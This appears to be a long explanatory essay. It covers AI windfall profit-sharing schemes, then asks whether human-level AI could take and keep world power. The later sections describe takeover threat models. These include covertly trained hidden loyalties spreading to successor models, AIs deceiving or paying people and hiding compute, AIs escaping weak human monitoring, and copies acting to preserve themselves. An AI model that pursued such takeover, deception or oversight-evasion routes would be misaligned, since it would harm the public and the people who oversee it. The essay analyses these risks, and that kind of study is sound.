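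The cost rises steeply as the profits get closer. By the same method, a company with an even chance of earning those profits in five years would face an expected cost of about $1.4 trillion, more than 2,000 times as much. O’Keefe and colleagues therefore wanted companies to sign before any of them had a clear prospect of a windfall. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives another reason to sign early. In its model of an AI race with no clear leader, a suitable clause can make every company better off in expectation and lead them all to take full safety precautions, presumably because a smaller prize justifies less risk.

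At least one company has offered to share a windfall because it feared criticism and nationalisation. Union Minière, a Belgian mining company, made huge profits from Congolese uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare in the Congo, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The Congolese had no say in the offer or in the governor's decision to turn it down, which he made because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

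Making a company keep its promise is harder than getting it to sign. The company could move the profits to a subsidiary, pay them to shareholders first, or sell its AI to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the contract could cover the whole corporate group, that American law restricts dividends when a company has debts to meet, and that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit. But they don't claim to have closed every loophole. A company that owed $488 billion a year could spend $100 billion on lawyers and lobbyists to escape a single year's payment and still save $388 billion.

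Even a company that plainly broke the contract might get away with it. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a forum post on English law, argues that courts lack a satisfactory remedy for a breach. A more basic difficulty is that courts rely on the state's power to enforce their orders, so the clause could work against a very rich company but not against one with a decisive strategic advantage.

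A tax would have the same weakness, though a government does not need the company's consent to impose one. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) accepted that taxation might be better overall, but they thought the clause had two advantages: its supporters need to persuade only individual companies rather than a majority of voters, and the money can go to people in other countries.

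### OpenAI's cap on returns

The clause is only a proposal, but OpenAI tried something similar for more than six years. It began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it announced a new company that could raise money from investors but would cap their returns (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company. In TechCrunch's example, if a $10 million investment returned $5 billion, the investor would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion.

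OpenAI negotiated the caps for later investors separately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post.

The 2019 announcement predicted that a successful OpenAI would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff, so the nonprofit stood to receive most of the money. The Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* guesses that the plan was to pay investors a tiny part of an enormous fortune and distribute the rest as a *universal basic income*, a regular payment to everyone. OpenAI never committed to that, and it said it might "update our implementation as the world changes".

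On 28 October 2025 OpenAI replaced the profit cap with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion and said it would receive more if the company's value reached a certain level. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft got 27 per cent, worth around $135 billion. At that valuation the foundation had about 26 per cent, which left about 47 per cent for employees and other investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now benefit in proportion to their holdings.

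The change leaves the foundation better off if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but much worse off in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have entitled investors and employees to a total of $500 billion, paid before the nonprofit received anything. If OpenAI eventually pays out $400 billion, the foundation's 26 per cent stake brings it $104 billion, whereas it would have received nothing under the caps. If OpenAI pays out $10 trillion, the stake brings in $2.6 trillion, whereas the foundation would have received $9.5 trillion under the caps.

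OpenAI dropped the cap before it had made a profit, so nobody learned whether it would have kept its promise. Investors stood to gain from the change, and eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure. A company that promises to give away its largest possible gains may struggle to raise as much money as rivals that make no such promise.

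The promise still had some value, because it gave public officials something to defend. OpenAI negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and Taylor says it made several changes as a result. The foundation ended up with control and a very large shareholding. But the people who were supposed to benefit, in principle everyone, had no vote on the new terms and, like the Tlaxcalans, could not enforce what they had been promised.

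Promising early makes agreement easier, because the company is sharing a fortune it may never make, but it also leaves the company years in which to renegotiate. Transferring shares is probably safer than promising future profits, since the recipient owns something from the start and courts are used to protecting shareholders.

### Public funds and taxes

Several American politicians want the government to own part of the AI industry. The most radical plan is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. A *sovereign wealth fund* is a pool of investments that a state owns. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time tax of half their shares. The fund would pay dividends to Americans and spend on needs such as housing and health care.

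LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* puts the value of the shares at about $7 trillion. The bill would allow the government to spend 5 per cent of the fund's value each year, which would be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American. Sanders gave the same figure for the first annual payments. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Many AI companies are not yet profitable, as Sanders acknowledged, so the fund could have almost nothing to distribute for years.

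Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a smaller plan from Altman, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give the government 5 per cent of their shares. These would be worth about $800 billion in total, or less than $2,500 per American. Norway's fund, built from oil revenue, holds about $2.2 trillion, or nearly $400,000 per Norwegian. Norway's fund lasts because the country spends the returns and keeps the capital, whereas Hill and Menke expect Altman's fund to run out.

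President Trump has talked about making the public a partner in AI companies. Asked about government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model is the 2025 deal in which the government paid the chipmaker Intel $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the company and took no board seat.

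Other proposals rely more on taxes or contributions from industry. In 2025 Senator Kelly's office published a plan for an industry-funded "AI Horizon Fund". Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a special tax on AI companies and, more recently, higher taxes on capital gains to pay for a basic income. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called in June 2026 for a national fund holding shares in AI companies and a minimum tax on people worth more than $100 million. He opposed a union's plan for a one-time 5 per cent tax on billionaires in California because "wealth is movable" (WTOP News, *Newsom urges a national ‘billionaires’ tax’ while fighting one in California*, 2026).

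None of these federal plans appears to have become law. According to the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the White House found that it could not create a sovereign wealth fund without Congress, so it began buying stakes in individual companies instead. By November 2026 Cato, a libertarian think tank, had counted 41 such companies, but the government had only announced 22 of those deals and had completed 15.

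A public shareholding in AI companies would also miss any profit that went to other businesses. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12* points out that most of the profit might go to the AI companies' suppliers or to businesses that use AI. Buying shares across the whole economy would reduce this risk. But if competition turned most of the gain into lower prices, there would be little profit for any fund to collect and less need for such a fund.

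These funds would do little for people outside the United States, who make up about 96 per cent of humanity. A government can win votes by taxing its AI companies to pay its own citizens, but it would win few by paying foreigners. The Future of Life Institute describes a fund in which everyone born on Earth would have a share, with initial money from AI companies. Forethought warns that excluded countries may steal the technology or attack. This gives governments a selfish reason to share, but only with countries that could do those things, and most of the poorest countries can't.

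People could also receive computing power instead of money. In 2024 Altman suggested a "universal basic compute", in which each person would own a share of an AI's computing time and could use it, sell it or give it away. This would come closer to sharing the technology itself, but the owners would still depend on whoever ran the data centres.

### Whether people could still insist on a share

All the public plans assume that governments will keep responding to ordinary people. Astral Codex Ten describes this as fairly likely. Voters may oppose wealth taxes today because they believe growth depends on rewarding investors and entrepreneurs, but they could feel less generous towards "immortal unemployed plutocrats" if AI ran the economy.

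A tax could reduce the importance of large fortunes without confiscating them. Suppose the economy grows by 10 per cent a year, and a rich family earns 15 per cent on its wealth and reinvests everything. Its wealth as a share of the economy doubles about every 16 years. If a tax reduces the family's return to 8 per cent, that share halves about every 38 years, although the family still gets richer.

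Many people would also gain through shares they already own. According to Prospect, seven large technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Anyone whose pension follows the index therefore owns a little of the AI industry. But only people who already have savings would gain this way.

Organised workers have already won some limits on automation. Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, gives the examples of Hollywood screenwriters, who won protections against AI-written scripts after striking in 2023, and American dockworkers, who won protection against fully automated equipment. They won these concessions because film studios and ports still needed them. A strike by people whose work AI could do more cheaply would be much less of a threat.

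The main opposing worry is that if AI does the work, a government can neglect its people without becoming weaker. In an essay summarised by Astral Codex Ten, the blogger No Set Gauge argues that democracies redistribute income partly because a strong country needs educated and productive workers, who can demand political rights and a share of what they produce. The blogger also argues that newcomers would find it hard to catch up with the rich, since AI would start the new businesses and everyone's investments would earn about the same return.

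Taxes on employment provided about 67 per cent of government revenue in the United States in 2024 and 46 per cent in Britain, according to Dorrell. If wages collapsed, governments would have to tax capital instead. Those taxes could support people well, but they would make governments dependent on a few companies, which could threaten to leave. Dorrell cites a study by researchers at the International Monetary Fund in which a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain reduced inequality but cost households more than twice as much in lost income as it raised in revenue.

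Oil states offer a partial test of what happens when governments don't depend on their people's work. A ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, buy support and pay for a large police force. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries using data from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after allowing for income and other differences. But in 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over a much longer period and found no general tendency for oil to make governments more authoritarian. Some of the countries in Ross's comparison may have been undemocratic before they found oil.

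Norway is the hopeful case. It discovered its large oil fields in 1969, when it was already a stable democracy with an effective tax system, and its people have kept the money and their political rights. The United States and Europe would also already be democracies when an AI windfall arrived. But Norwegians continued to work and pay taxes, and oil cannot replace soldiers or officials. An AI that could replace workers, soldiers and officials would reduce people's bargaining power much further than oil has.

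Laws passed while people's work is still valuable have a better chance of lasting than demands made afterwards, because repealing a law takes a majority of legislators. OpenAI, by contrast, needed only its investors and two attorneys general to accept the end of its profit cap. But there may not be time for reform as gradual as the reform that ended the dominance of British landowners.

### Income without power

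*Democratising AI* (2023) treats profit-sharing as one of several things people mean by democratising the technology. A company could share much of its profits without giving anyone else control. Under the Windfall Clause, a company whose profits equalled half of world output would give away about 44 per cent of them. It would still own the AI and would keep the equivalent of 28 per cent of world output every year, more than the United States produces now.

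A powerful company can also owe nothing under the clause. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, each of the four dominant AI companies earns profits of only about 0.015 per cent of world output, which is too little to trigger a payment.

Sharing profits can increase the power of the people who give them away. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post, argues that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers, giving them more effective wealth and power than ordinary corporate governance would. This would depend on who chose the recipients, since an independent body would leave managers with much less influence than a foundation run by their friends.

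Sanders tries to share power as well as income. His fund would hold voting shares so that the public could block harmful developments, but seven board members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would cast the votes. The fund would have half the votes in every large American AI company, so a president who controlled the board would have more power over the industry than any single company has today. Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* quotes a former Biden administration official who called the government's stakes in the AI supply chain potentially "an important point of leverage for a future president of either party". The Windfall Trust brief adds that a government with shares in the leading companies might protect their profits from regulation and new competitors.

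The Gulf monarchies show that people can share in a state's wealth without having much power over its government. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates each have sovereign wealth funds worth around $1 trillion, according to Hill and Menke. Their citizens receive generous public services and subsidies but cannot vote their rulers out.

O'Keefe and colleagues say one advantage of the Windfall Clause is that people who receive the money would be less likely to react to AI in a way that destabilises society. This is a benefit if the payer is accountable to the recipients, but it would be equally useful to an unaccountable ruler, since people who lived on the ruler's payments would have less reason to resist and more to lose if they tried.

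## Whether human-level AI would face the limits that human rulers face

No ruler has ever been secure enough to govern the whole world. The Mongol empire covered about a sixth of the world's land at its height and had split into rival states within a century. The British Empire covered about a quarter around 1920 and lost most of that land within fifty years.

Many able and ruthless people have tried to conquer as much as they could, and none of them took the world and kept it. One could argue from this record that an AI of human intelligence would fail too, because it would be no cleverer than they were. If that is right, nobody needs to worry about a decisive strategic advantage until AI is much more intelligent than people.

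Conquerors probably failed for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. They had to reward supporters, trust subordinates who might betray them, and direct organisations too large for one person to understand. Many also stopped when they had enough, and all of them died. These problems would limit human-level AI only if it shared them, which may depend on whether a person commands obedient AIs or an AI acts for itself.

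A similar disagreement came up in a forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. One objection was that the argument proves too much, since power is useful to people too. A defender of the argument was largely unpersuaded by the comparison and asked what would happen if there were a unified human agent who cared nothing for the freedom or welfare of others. No such agent has ever existed on a large scale, because every large human group consists of people with their own aims.

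### Paying supporters

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, explains why rulers need supporters. In its *selectorate theory*, the selectorate is everyone who could join a ruler's winning coalition. A ruler keeps the coalition loyal by offering its members more than a challenger can credibly promise them.

In a simplified example, a ruler collects $1 billion a year and needs 1,000 supporters, whom he can choose from 100,000 officers and officials. A challenger promises to divide the whole billion among the ruler's supporters, or $1 million each. But after winning, the challenger could replace any of them with someone else from the 100,000, so a supporter who changes sides has only about a 1 per cent chance of a lasting place. The promise is therefore worth about $10,000 a year to each supporter. The ruler can beat it by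 paying each of them slightly more than that, which costs about $10 million in total, and can keep or spend the other $990 million.

In this example, the share of revenue a ruler must spend on loyalty equals the number of supporters the ruler needs divided by the number of people who could fill those places.

| Supporters needed | People who could fill the places | Share of revenue spent on loyalty |
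|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 12 | 83% |

AI could let a ruler do without most of the coalition that rulers have depended on. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, from the soldiers who surround a parliament to the officials who keep the government running afterwards. If AI can do this work, a head of state or the head of an AI company may need only a handful of people to take and hold power.

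The last row of the table shows why this might not make the ruler safe. Suppose only twelve engineers can operate the AI workforce, and the ruler needs ten of them. A challenger who won could hardly replace them, so they can believe the challenger's promises, and the ruler has to match those promises. A ruler can pay soldiers little partly because there are so many of them. The ruler would therefore want to make the engineers replaceable too, perhaps by having AI do their jobs.

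An AI acting for itself would not have to pay its own copies. They would need chips and electricity, but they would not demand territory or threaten to join a rival. The AI would probably need human helpers at first, as Cortés needed the Tlaxcalans to defeat the Aztecs, but most could be ordinary workers or contractors who did not know whom they were working for. If it could hire from millions of people online, it would pay them the going wage. It would have to offer far more to a general or a head of government, because few people could replace them.

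### Disloyal subordinates

Even well-paid subordinates may refuse a ruler's orders. In *Tom Davidson*, an interview by Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson points out that soldiers are obliged to refuse illegal orders, and that officials asked to carry out mass surveillance would probably delay and question its legality. The possibility of refusal spreads power well beyond the person at the top. AIs programmed for "complete obedience" would not provide this protection.

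Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly replace staff with AIs that obey only the leader. Someone at an AI company could secretly train a model to serve them, and that model could pass on its hidden loyalty to later models it helped build, including those used by the army. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, develop weapons or break into military systems.

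Bostrom also expected loyalty to help with secrecy, because an AI project made up of "perfectly loyal parts" would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and a few spies were enough to give the Soviet Union the design of the bomb.

But loyalty would not stop others from making the same discovery. Bostrom mentions that by the early 1970s, British government cryptographers had worked out the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. They kept their work secret, but academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978.

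Identical subordinates are also risky for a conspirator. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that nobody exposes it. If the plotter instead uses 100 copies of one AI that all make the same decision, that chance rises to 95 per cent. But in the other 5 per cent of cases, every copy turns against the plot, and the plotter has no more willing subordinates to try.

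AI could also make coups harder. If a company trained its models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and the training worked, every copy would refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies and governments to adopt such rules, check models for secret loyalties, and give several groups access to the most capable systems. Whether these safeguards would work depends on who controls the training and who can inspect it. A president who could order a company to remove the restriction would be in a stronger position than one who had to persuade a reluctant army.

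The ruler would also have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thinks that someone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for the AI to take power itself, because the plotter could not easily have people watch it. A dictator can have the secret police watch the army, but would lose that protection by using copies of a single model for both. Buying AIs from competing companies might be safer, if those companies would sell them.

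If an AI is acting for itself, its copies will want the same outcome only if their aim does not depend on which copy achieves it. If each copy mainly wants to keep itself running, two identical copies will compete for the last available chip, just as identical twins may both want the same throne.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favour groups of copied minds whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. He was writing about software copies of human brains, but the reasoning applies to other AI that can be copied. Shulman also notes that copies diverge over time. A copy that runs a factory for ten years may come to value different things from one that negotiates with a government. A group could limit this by regularly deleting its members and starting again from a saved original, but it would lose whatever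 they had learned and not written down.

### Directing a large organisation

A ruler with loyal subordinates still has to know what orders to give. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because much of the necessary knowledge is scattered among many people. A shopkeeper knows what her customers like, and a dispatcher knows which lorry is half empty. They could not write down everything they know, and no planner could read it all in time to use it.

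In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both parts of this argument. AI can turn more local knowledge into data that a headquarters can use, and it can process far more data than a human manager.

They use a model with a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Whoever owns the cafés has more reason to work at improving them. The number λ is how many times more valuable effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés. The number α measures how well a manager could do without headquarters, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (just as well). If local knowledge cannot move, it is better for the managers to own the cafés. If it can, central ownership is sure to produce more whenever

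λ > 1 + 3α

If α is 0.2, for example, central ownership wins when coordination makes effort at least 1.6 times as valuable. This condition is sufficient, so central ownership may also win when coordination is worth less.

For a chain with *N* identical cafés and a headquarters that can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α(N + 1) / (N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is still 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of 20, λ has to be above 6. If AI lets it keep track of all 100, λ only has to be above 1.2. So in this model better information processing alone could turn an industry of independent owners into a single chain.

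Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some signs of this in American retailing. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to give away samples. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales has risen from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. That fits their argument, but chains could also have grown because of cheap imports or better lorries, and retailing is still far from being controlled by a single firm.

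They also discuss reasons decisions might stay local. Machines may continue to miss rare situations for which they have little data, signals take time to travel, and people may insist on human judges and doctors. They expect these exceptions to matter less as AI improves. However, they think local decisions may work better during periods of upheaval, and someone trying to take over a country would be acting in such a period.

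Wei Dai took the argument further in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, a 2019 LessWrong post. Large companies save money by spreading fixed costs, but their employees have different aims, so monitoring and office politics cost more as the company grows. At some size these costs outweigh the savings. If every worker were an AI with the chief executive's aims, most of those costs would disappear and the company could keep growing. Dai saw no economic reason why copies of one AI should not run everything. He thought a country might therefore put its whole economy under one AI and out-compete countries that refused to.

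This would help a dictator at home more than it would help one country dominate others. If several countries have similar AI, each can reorganise in the same way and none gains an advantage over the others. A country that refused to reorganise would become relatively poorer, but that alone would not make it disappear or change its government. An economy run by one kind of mind might also produce fewer new ideas, and the same mistake could occur everywhere at once.

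Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, which found that groups of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) often did no better than one good agent. In January 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described similar trouble in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. When it gave its agents equal status and let them organise themselves, twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. They also avoided difficult tasks. Cursor got much better results by making some agents planners and others workers, as people do on large projects.

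In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had 16 copies of Claude write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) reports that they produced about 100,000 lines of code for roughly $20,000, and that the result could compile the Linux operating system. But at one stage all 16 copies kept finding the same bug, fixing it and overwriting one another's work, and Carlini had to find a way to give them different parts of the problem.

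AI copies that share an aim have no office politics, but somebody still has to divide the work. Agents may be getting better at dividing it themselves. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported large-scale coordination among OpenAI's agents. If that finding holds up, AIs can already cooperate in large numbers, though running a country would be much harder.

### Numbers, chips and rivals

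The comparison with human rulers is also misleading because it compares one AI with one person. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped lead the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs could defeat humanity without being superintelligent if there were enough of them. Training a model takes much more computing power than running it, so whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year.

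If, for example, training a human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and running each copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, the computing power used for training could run about 320 million copies for a year. The result depends heavily on these guesses. Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek-R1 is only 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That much computing power could produce about 54 trillion tokens from the model, enough for roughly 170,000 copies, the headcount of a large company or a small army, to write ten tokens a second for a year.

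Copies could also work faster than people and without rest. In the interview with Gultasli, Davidson imagines past crises in which democratic governments moved ten times more slowly than the events around them, so that a decision that took a day in effect took ten. An opponent that can hold a thousand planning meetings overnight could get ahead of a cabinet even without better ideas.

But every copy needs hardware, which people make and maintain. In a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Wu (2022) calculates that AlphaGo, which beat a leading Go player in 2016, used about 164,000 watts, compared with about 20 for a human brain. At AlphaGo's rate, 320 million copies would need more than twice the energy the whole world uses. Newer chips are far more efficient, but even at 1,000 watts each, the copies would use about a tenth of the world's electricity.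 That much power use would be hard to hide, and people could easily cut it off.

A human leader with an AI workforce would still need chips, electricity and equipment. Chips fail and become outdated, and the factories that make the best ones are spread across several countries. The people who run power stations and data centres, and the foreign firms that sell the equipment, could therefore become part of the winning coalition, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. They would lose that position once robots could build and repair everything. If AI gets good at office work long before it gets good at physical work, there might be a period of years in which a would-be ruler could replace officials but would still depend on electricians.

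Karnofsky replies that AIs could work around this at first by paying or deceiving people. They might earn or steal money, rent computers and build a base that governments could not easily attack. This is possible, but the AIs would have to stay hidden or useful for a long time. An AI that companies and armies already depended on would have a much easier start, because switching it off would also shut down much of the economy.

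Rivals would probably have similar AI. Wu argues that it usually takes less time to develop a defence than to achieve domination, and that a scientific breakthrough takes time to turn into power. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but nobody had an atomic bomb until 1945. Leading AI developers have recently been months apart, which would give the leader little time to use an advantage before others had millions of copies of their own AI.

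Comparable AI in rival countries protects those countries better than it protects a leader's own citizens. If an American president used AI to seize power, an equally good Chinese model would not help Congress much. The president's American opponents would need access to capable AI themselves, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want more than one group to have it.

Intelligence may also matter less in a struggle for power than the argument assumes. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) points out that money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also help people gain power, and an AI might begin with little of any of them. The most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. *Superintelligence 8*, another set of notes from Grace's reading group, reports an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis to Bostrom's argument that a small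 improvement in brains gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis replied that much larger improvements earlier in evolution had no such effect. For example, elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

Grace and Davis give good reasons to doubt that one human-level AI in a laboratory could take over the world. Their reasons apply less to AIs that companies have already put in charge of money, customers and machines, since those AIs would have many of the other things Grace lists. The original argument also looks weaker here, because human intelligence, the limit it relies on, is not the one that matters most.

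### Caution and satisfied appetites

*Superintelligence* lists several reasons why a human group with a decisive advantage might choose not to take over. People often value each additional gain less than the last. They follow rules, such as never starting a war, rather than always seeking the best possible result. They may be confused or unsure about their position, they find it hard to act together, and a takeover has drawbacks. Members of a conspiracy also have to worry that a smaller group of insiders will throw them out afterwards.

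The first of these reasons can have a large effect. Suppose a leader values ruling one country at 90, ruling the world at 100 and losing everything at 0. The leader should try to take over the world only if the chance of success is above 90 per cent. An actor that values power in proportion to resources, and already has 5 per cent of the world's resources, should try if the chance is above 5 per cent. A reader of Grace's 2014 notes similarly argued that the United States, when it alone had atomic weapons, would probably have refused a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but that an AI that wanted the resources of the whole universe might accept it.

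Giving a human leader an AI workforce would not make the leader more ambitious, but it would remove some other reasons for restraint. Good AI advisers could reduce confusion, and obedient AIs would make coordinated action easier. If a takeover became easy and safe, even a leader with modest ambitions might try it. Most dictators have wanted to rule only one country, so limited ambition is better protection against a world empire than against a coup.

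Bostrom thought these reasons would restrain an AI less than they restrain people. That depends on what the AI wants, which nobody can yet predict well. Grace summarises the usual reasons for expecting a superhuman AI to pursue goals: AI that does so may be more valuable to its buyers, training may produce goals that nobody intended, and an AI with some tendency to pursue goals may develop a stronger one. None of these implies that the goals are unlimited. Wu argues that the best overall plan for an AI with many different aims might not involve controlling the world. An AI could want to finish its task, or have learned from human writing to dislike conquest. But if many AIs exist, one with unlimited aims might be enough to cause trouble.

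Even an ambitious AI might do better by trading with people than by fighting them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed letting AIs own property and make contracts. An AI that people can switch off or retrain at any time has little to lose by fighting, but if it could earn and keep money, it would have a reason to leave the legal system in place.

How well property rights restrain an AI depends on what it expects to gain by violating them. Suppose it can get 40 by trading, while a takeover would bring it 100 but use up 20 whether or not it succeeded. It can expect to gain more by attacking only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. In Yudkowsky's example from 2008, sharing brings 10 and taking over brings 1,000. If the attempt again uses up 20, the AI can expect to gain more by attacking if its chance is above 3 per cent. Property rights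 could therefore keep the peace among AIs and people of similar strength, but they would probably do less to restrain an AI with a decisive advantage, since nobody could enforce them against it.

Conflict between AIs may follow the same pattern as conflict between human rulers. If several owners have AIs of similar strength, each owner would lose a lot by fighting, and the AIs might be good at negotiating settlements. The outcome could look like today's world, with many powerful actors and none in charge, or the AIs might agree among themselves to divide up what people now control.

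### Succession and lock-in

A human ruler's advantage usually weakens when the ruler dies. Alexander the Great left no heir able to rule when he died in 323 BC, and his generals fought over his empire for decades. Naming an heir early creates a different problem, because the heir then has a reason to remove the ruler.

AI would not solve the problem of succession for a human ruler. A dictator could leave instructions for an obedient AI workforce, but people would still compete to control it. The competition could even become fiercer. A usurper today has to win over thousands of officers one at a time, but if an AI army obeys whoever holds certain passwords, stealing them could be enough.

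An AI does not age, and it can keep backups. But a human-level AI would not stay ahead for long without building a better successor, and it would then face a succession problem of its own, because the successor might have different aims. If it did not know how to make the successor share its aims, it could either risk being replaced or stop improving and let others overtake it.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman are more confident that an advantage could last. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), they argue that human-level AI would make it possible to preserve almost any set of values and to build institutions that pursue them for millions or even trillions of years. They assume that people have learned to give AI the aims they intend. An institution could then store a precise record of its values, or whole minds that understand them. It could check its AI officials against these originals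 and replace any whose aims had drifted with a fresh copy.

Storing many copies makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of its founding record, and each has a 1 per cent chance of damage every year. If it compares them each year and restores the damaged ones from the majority, the record is lost only if three copies fail in the same year. That would happen about once in 100,000 years, or about once in two billion years with eleven copies. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they have to be in different places and protected in different ways.

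The institution would also have to be safe from outside attack, because a leading country with strong rivals could preserve its values perfectly and still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They therefore explain how a decisive advantage could become permanent, but not how a single actor could get one.

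One objection is that an institution has to interpret its rules as well as preserve them, because a rule written today will not clearly cover situations that nobody has imagined yet. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that the institution could consult the original minds. But to judge a dispute in the year 10,000, a mind from today would first have to learn a great deal about that world, which might change its values. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson expects software minds to become less flexible with experience, just as large programs become harder to modify after years of changes. An institution that kept restarting its minds would avoid this, but it would have to teach them everything again, and whoever chose the lessons would have a good deal of influence over the verdict.

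This makes trillions of years seem doubtful, at least for an institution that keeps making complicated decisions. A simple aim, such as preventing anyone else from building an army, would be easier to preserve. An advantage also doesn't have to last nearly that long to be durable in a way that matters to the people living under it. A regime whose AIs stayed loyal for only 200 years would last longer than any one-party state has so far.
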